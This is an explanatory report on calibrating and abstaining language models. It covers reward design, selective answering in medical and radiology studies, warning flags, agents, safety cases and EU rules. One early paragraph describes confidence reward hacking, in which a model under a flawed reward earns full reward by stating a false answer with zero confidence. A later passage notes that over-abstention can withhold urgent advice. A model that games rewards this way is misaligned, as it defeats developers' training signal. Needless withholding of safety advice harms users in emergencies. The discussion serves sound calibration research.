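Developers can go further and change the model itself. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each, usually gives reward only for being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that such training often worsens calibration and can increase false answers on other kinds of question. They add a Brier score to the reward. If *h* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *C* is the stated confidence, the reward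 has the form

$$R = h - (C-h)^2$$

If an answer has probability *q* of being right, the model gets its highest expected reward, *q*², by stating a confidence of exactly *q*. This reward increases with *q*, so the model also has an incentive to give the answer most likely to be right.

The first term is essential because, without it, a model could earn the maximum reward of 0 by writing an obviously false answer and stating 0% confidence. Under the second term alone, −(*C* − *h*)², an answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, would earn −0.21 on average. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They found that it can occur on practical datasets when the reward permits it, and they show how to construct rewards that prevent it.

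With calibrated confidence scores, the operator can decide when the model should abstain by applying Chow's rule with whatever penalties for errors and abstentions suit the use. A model trained to abstain makes that decision itself.

### A trained habit or an outside rule

TruthRL, a method from 2026, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward, usually 0, for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues compared it with external cut-offs when each answered the same share of questions, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

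They begin by separating two ways to lower the error rate. A method can give better answers, or it can make better choices about which answers to withhold. If *r*₀ is the original error rate and *c* is the coverage, the error rate among answered questions is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here *G*_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answered questions. *G*_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. For the cut-off that withheld 300 of 1,000 answers, *r*₀ is 0.2, *c* is 0.7, *G*_ans is 0 and *G*_dis is 140/300, which gives the same 8.6% error rate as before. If training corrected 30 of the 60 remaining errors, the rate would fall to 4.3% even though the model had not become better at choosing what to withhold.

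TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a cut-off on semantic entropy. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about 5 percentage points.

This suggests training a model only to answer well and adding a cut-off afterwards, which Zhang and colleagues call TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). The table compares TAPS with three methods that train a model to abstain. R-Tuning teaches the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. Each row shows average error rates among answered questions, with TAPS's cut-off set to match the trained method's coverage.

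| Trained method | Trained method | Original model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

The best version of TAPS uses a classifier on the model's hidden states, so it is a white-box method. The version that uses semantic entropy scores answers from ten text samples and performed about as well as TruthRL. Users of a closed model cannot run the training stage, but the provider has normally already trained the model for accuracy, and users can add the cut-off themselves.

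The outside rule was much easier to adjust than abstention learned in training. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, an abstention reward of 0.5 should make a model answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. An abstention reward of −0.5 should lower that threshold to 25% and raise coverage substantially. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, but in eight of nine settings their coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, coverage was 79%, 78% and 77% respectively.

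In further tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the reward for abstaining gave only coarse control over how often the model answered. When an abstention earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. Raising the reward to −0.9 should have made it withhold only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right, but coverage dropped sharply, and further increases had little effect. An operator can make such a model answer less often by adding a cut-off, but cannot recover answers the model has learned not to give.

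Training a model for accuracy can make its uncertainty harder to measure. For Llama 3.1 8B, it often lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy. With a semantic entropy cut-off set to match R-Tuning's coverage on trivia questions, the error rate was 7.1% before accuracy training and 9.7% after it, even though the model had become more accurate overall. A classifier on hidden states largely avoided the problem because the researchers retrained it on the new model. A user who sees only text can't retrain such a classifier, and can find out whether an upgrade has weakened the score only by testing it again on labelled questions.

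## Abstention in medicine and other high-stakes use

The last premise in the case for abstention is that withholding or flagging doubtful answers reduces harm. Medical studies mostly test the narrower claim that the remaining answers are more accurate. Whether patients benefit also depends on what replaces the withheld answers and how clinicians use the rest.

### Medical examination questions

In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), Singhal, Azizi and colleagues ran an early test of abstention with Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The model answered MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. For each question, they sampled 41 answers with step-by-step reasoning and withheld the answer if too few agreed. When the system deferred 45% of the questions, its accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

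In its main result, the model answered 67.6% of the four-option questions correctly. If its accuracy before deferral was about the same in the deferral analysis, roughly half of the deferred answers were right, and 17.5% of the answers it still gave were wrong. Singhal and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

Clinicians often have to act on incomplete information, but exam questions rarely test this. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built the MedAbstain benchmark to test it. They took 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions, and had GPT-4.1-mini remove the most important fact from each. They tested models on the complete and incomplete versions, with and without an option to abstain.

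They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction sets, which list the options that remain plausible. The simpler of their two versions keeps every option *y* that satisfies

$$1 - p(y) \le \hat{q}$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of the token for that option. They set the cut-off *q̂* using 30% of the questions, so that about 90% of the sets would contain the right answer. If *q̂* is 0.85 and the options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains the first two. A larger set means more uncertainty. This is not a black-box method, because it needs token probabilities.

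Models differed widely in how often they abstained. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 56% of complete AMBOSS questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 1.4%, when prompted to reason step by step without examples. Adding four solved examples to the prompt cut Qwen's rate to 17%. If an operator let the model decide when to abstain, a small change in the prompt could therefore greatly change the share of questions it answered.

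According to the published results, GPT-4.1 never abstained on AMBOSS. When it answered without step-by-step reasoning, removing the key fact from questions lowered its accuracy from 76% to 60%. Its average prediction set grew from 2.4 options to 3.3, so its token probabilities did reflect some of the missing information, although a second version of the measure barely changed. An external cut-off could have used that signal to trigger abstention. The reported zero abstention rate needs checking because, in one setting, GPT-4o has identical accuracy and set sizes for complete and incomplete questions, which suggests a copying error.

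Machcha and colleagues also conclude that offering an option to abstain raises uncertainty more than removing a key fact does. Part of that effect arises because an extra option allows every set to be larger. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's average set on complete questions grew from 5.71 options to exactly 6.71. Its sets apparently contained every option in both cases, so the increase of 1 is not evidence of a change in the model's uncertainty.

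In a small check, human annotators judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 incomplete questions. The Qwen models they examined abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11.

In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best off-the-shelf model recognised diagnostic uncertainty with an accuracy of only 0.057 on MIMIC, a set of hospital records. Fine-tuning raised the scores to between 0.594 and 0.658. Users of closed models usually can't fine-tune them this way, so they depend on an outside rule or on the provider.

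### Familiar patterns and false agreement

An outside rule based on agreement is also less reliable when a question resembles a familiar one. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions to exploit this. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which usually suggests a bleed in the brain, but was born without a brain. In response to another, a model recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a cuff that does not exist.

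Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions, while the four best models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored between 48% and 52%. Each model answered every question 15 times, and the agreement between runs was used as a measure of its confidence. All four models were overconfident by this measure, and smaller models were more so.

The sampling method probably exaggerated the models' overconfidence. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, and created variation by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. Samples at a temperature of 1 would probably have disagreed more. The questions were also deliberately misleading and the models date from 2024, so the results show that a model's answers to a medical question can agree and still be wrong, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

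### Semantic entropy on radiology images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller test of a text-only score. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 medical images, each with a question. 500 images came from a public benchmark, and 206 were hospital cases that required a diagnosis. The researchers drew 15 answers per question at a temperature of 1, had the same model group them by two-way entailment, and checked a separate low-temperature answer. A medical student graded the answers and referred doubtful ones to two senior radiologists.

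The table shows the results with the stricter of two cut-offs. The counts of withheld answers follow from the published accuracies.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions answered | 334 of 706 | 499 of 706 |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 262 of 341 | 161 of 319 |
| Right answers withheld | 110 of 365 | 46 of 387 |

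(The paper prints 63.8% for GPT-4.1's final accuracy, but its results for the two sets of images, and its own figure for the improvement, give 68.3%.)

Much of these large gains comes from a change in the mix of questions answered. The public benchmark has four categories of 125 questions each. Three cover the kind of scan, the plane and the organ shown, and both models got most of these right. The fourth asks what is abnormal, and GPT-4o got only 13.6% of those right. With the cut-off, GPT-4o answered 114 questions about the kind of scan but only 11 about abnormalities.

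If the system had withheld the same number of answers in each category but picked them at random, GPT-4o's accuracy on the benchmark would still have risen from 59.0% to about 72.6%, compared with the 79.0% it reached. Roughly two thirds of the gain therefore came from avoiding a hard category. For GPT-4.1, the share was nearly nine tenths. A radiologist can usually tell immediately which organ a scan shows, and is more likely to want help with the hard category, which the system mostly declined to answer.

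On abnormalities, the cut-off lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 12.8% to 9.7%. Of the 31 answers that passed, 28 were wrong. GPT-4o answered only 29 of the 206 hospital cases and got 14 right.

The score can also lead the system to answer when fewer samples agree and abstain when more do. The cut-off is 0.3 with base-10 logarithms, or 0.69 nats. If nine of 15 samples give one answer and six give another, the entropy is 0.67 nats and the system answers. If 12 of the 15 (80%) agree and the other three all differ, the entropy is 0.72 nats and the system abstains. In a clinic, an operator might prefer a rule based on the share of samples that support the displayed answer.

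Cost and speed are manageable. Testing all pairs of 15 answers takes 210 entailment checks, and the researchers estimate the total cost at about $0.72 per question, including $0.61 for the checks. With requests run in parallel, the process takes about six seconds, twice as long as a single answer.

Wienholt and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and call for prospective studies of how such a filter affects radiologists' work and patients' outcomes. A person had already chosen the most informative slice from each scan, so the results are a best case.

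### Where a withheld question goes

A fallback helps only if it is more accurate than the model on the questions where the model's answers are withheld, which can be much easier or harder than average. Of GPT-4o's 372 withheld answers to radiology questions, 110 (30%) were right, so even a mediocre fallback would have done better. In the earlier example of a model that gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, 196 of the 210 withheld answers were right, so a fallback would need to be right more than 93% of the time to match the model. As models improve, fewer people and systems will be accurate enough to serve as useful fallbacks.

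Retrieval is often the option that needs the fewest resources. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* proposes semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work. It also recommends drawing answers from pre-approved sources, partly because the system can then refuse when the sources contain no evidence. Retrieval can settle a question about a drug's dose, but it helps less when the difficulty is interpreting an image.

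Routing withheld questions to a stronger model helps only if that model is more accurate on those questions. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o overall but slightly less accurate on abnormalities, so routing questions about abnormalities from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would not have helped.

In medicine, questions that a model declines to answer usually go to a human expert, who can also be wrong. On 20 of the 100 questions in the study by Kim and colleagues, most of the five physicians were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20, and the physicians averaged 36%. The comparison favours the model because the researchers selected the questions by the physicians' errors. Still, an expert who is better overall may not be better on a particular set of referred questions.

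Wienholt and colleagues cite a shortage of radiologists and argue that human review of every output is not scalable. Yet they also advise against acting on any output in safety-critical use until a radiologist has verified it. If radiologists must check the accepted answers too, the filter does not reduce the number of cases they review. It does reduce the number of wrong suggestions they see, from 341 to 79 for GPT-4o, but it also removes 110 correct ones.

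Sometimes the best response is to ask for more information. Kim and colleagues included an option to seek more clinical data in 53 of their 100 questions, and the annotators who reviewed MedAbstain counted a request for more information or further tests as a form of abstention. If a patient asks whether a painkiller is safe and doesn't mention being pregnant, asking about pregnancy is more useful than either an answer or a refusal. Repeated sampling may not show that this question is needed, because all ten samples can be answers for the same typical patient.

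### Withholding or warning

A system can also show a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it. This keeps the doubtful answers that are correct available and lets a clinician apply knowledge that the model lacks. But a clinician who has read a wrong answer may find it hard to ignore, even with a warning.

Hospital staff who hear many false alarms tend to stop responding to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The same could happen with uncertainty flags if most of them mark correct answers. About 70% of flags would mark a wrong answer for GPT-4o on radiology images, but only 14 of 210, or one in 15, would do so for the model with 20 errors in 1,000.

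The absence of a warning can also mislead. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and an unflagged answer may look as though the system has approved it. Suppose that, without any flags, a clinician checks half of the 1,000 answers at random and so catches 10 of the 20 errors. With flags, she checks only flagged answers:

| Clinician's behaviour | Answers checked | Errors caught |
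|---|---|---|
| No flags, checks half of all answers | 500 | 10 |
| Checks every flagged answer | 210 | 14 |
| Checks half of the flagged answers | 105 | 7 |

A clinician who checks every flag catches more errors with less than half the work, but if alarm fatigue leads her to check only half of them, more errors get through than before the system had any warnings. The score's AUROC is the same in both cases.

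Wienholt and colleagues did not determine whether a high rejection rate would increase clinicians' trust or make the system impractical, or whether selective answering would lead clinicians to rely too much on the answers that remain. With GPT-4o, almost a quarter of those answers were still wrong.

The form of the warning may matter too. A clinician may find "nine of 15 answers named a cyst and six named a tumour" more useful than "uncertainty 0.67", which gives her little to act on. From the breakdown she can see what to look for and judge whether the disagreement affects treatment. A system can also ask for her own reading before it shows the model's, so that she cannot simply adopt it.

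### When silence does harm

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* warns that overconfidence can lead to unsafe recommendations, while underconfidence can make a model less clinically useful. In an emergency, too much caution can itself be dangerous. Chow's rule can account for this by assigning a greater loss to abstaining than to a wrong answer.

Suppose someone describes sudden chest pain, and ten sampled answers give a heart attack as the likely cause four times, a panic attack three times and acid reflux three times. The discrete semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, well above the cut-off in the radiology study. But all ten answers may also include advice to call an ambulance. A system that scored the whole answer would withhold that advice along with the uncertain diagnosis. Scoring each claim separately, or only the recommended action, would let the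 system give the advice.

As a safeguard, a system that detects a possible emergency and cannot give a reliable answer can display advice that clinicians wrote in advance. It should do so without waiting for the samples to finish, and it should not make the user wait in a queue for human review, although a delay of six seconds may be acceptable.

Leaving out part of an answer can also do harm. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, counts a response as harmful if it contains unsafe advice or omits something necessary for safety. The share of harmful responses ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pass rates were 88.7% to 100% for recognising urgency, but 18.4% to 94.3% for awareness of contraindications (reasons not to use a treatment). Deleting claims that appear in only a few samples could make this worse by removing correct contraindications.

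### Law and finance

In law and finance, a direct check can often replace an uncertainty score. If a model cites a court case, a program can look it up in a database, which will expose an invented case even if the model names it in every sample. Sampling is more useful where no such check exists, as when the case is real but the model may have misread the judgment. Similarly, a program can check a quoted revenue figure against the company's filing, but it can't check a forecast of next year's revenue that way.

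The value of abstaining also depends on how much time is left. A lawyer who asks for a filing deadline and gets no answer can check the court's rules if there is time, but a referral is no use if it arrives after the deadline.

The financial test by Moslonka and colleagues concerned missing documents, not false answers, so it does not establish that abstention would reduce losses.

### Agents that take actions

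An agent is a system in which a model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a payment system. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) observes that most research on uncertainty still concerns single questions and answers. It identifies four difficulties for agents: choosing an estimator, combining uncertainty from different kinds of source, tracking how uncertainty changes during an interaction, and a lack of detailed benchmarks.

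Sampling whole runs is expensive. If a task takes 30 steps of 1,000 tokens, one run costs $1.20 in output charges at the Claude Fable 5.2 price used earlier, and ten more cost $12. The actions' effects are a larger problem. An agent can't send a payment ten times to see whether the results agree, so the operator must either use a simulated environment or sample proposed actions without carrying them out.

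Disagreement between runs is also harder to interpret, because many plans can succeed. An agent that arranges a trip may book the flight first in five samples and the hotel first in the other five. The entropy of the next action is then 0.69 nats, even though both plans lead to the same trip. Comparing the final bookings would remove this false disagreement, but it requires running every sample to completion.

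Scoring every step can also interrupt many error-free runs. If each of 30 correct steps has an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, 79% of error-free runs will stop at least once. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce interruptions but miss more errors. Operators can instead check mainly the actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or sending money, and let the agent search and read without interruption.

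Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty doesn't suit LLM agents. They add underspecification as a source of uncertainty, which arises when the user has not fully defined the task or supplied the necessary information. If someone asks an agent to "book the usual hotel", neither better training nor more samples will reveal which hotel they mean. They propose that agents reduce this uncertainty by asking follow-up questions and describe what remains in words as well as numbers.

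An agent must detect that it lacks information before it can ask for help. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews methods that use uncertainty to trigger questions or human help, and reports a recurring finding that agents are systematically overconfident. If an agent makes a mistake early on, all its samples at a later step start from that mistake, so agreement between proposed actions can also mislead.

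### What a safety case could claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a system that abstains, it would need to limit the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose experts check 300 accepted answers and find no errors. The 95% upper bound on the true error rate is still about 1%, because a system with that error rate would pass such a test about one time in 20:

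$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

The table shows how many accepted answers a test needs for stricter claims.

| Claimed upper limit on error rate | Accepted answers needed if none is wrong | Accepted answers needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 29,960 | about 47,400 |

The number of questions must be even larger, because the system doesn't answer all of them. GPT-4o's coverage in the radiology study was 47%, and at that rate it would take about 6,300 questions to get 2,995 accepted answers. Even a 1% limit may be too weak for a busy service, because it allows up to 100 wrong answers in every 10,000 the service gives a day.

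The calculation assumes that experts recognise every error. If they miss half, finding no errors in 300 answers supports an upper limit of only about 2% on the error rate. The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of those in use. Suppose the model is always wrong about one rare condition that accounts for 0.5% of accepted answers. A test of 300 accepted answers has a 22% chance of including no case of it, and patients with that condition would bear all the harm. High-risk groups therefore need separate tests.

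A safety case based on thousands of expert checks may soon be out of date, because upgrading the model can invalidate the evidence. Wienholt and colleagues suggest that approaching zero risk would mean limiting a system to a closed set of questions and answers vetted by experts. Such a system is far easier to test but loses most of a language model's usefulness.

A safety case also has to show that the error rate is tolerable, given how severe the errors are and how likely someone is to catch them. This requires studies of people using the system, because counting correct answers can't establish it.

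European law approaches the problem mainly through human oversight. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, as *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* notes. Article 14 specifically mentions automation bias, and Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Neither article requires an uncertainty score with each answer, although a provider could use one to support oversight. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, which The National Law Review published in July 2026.
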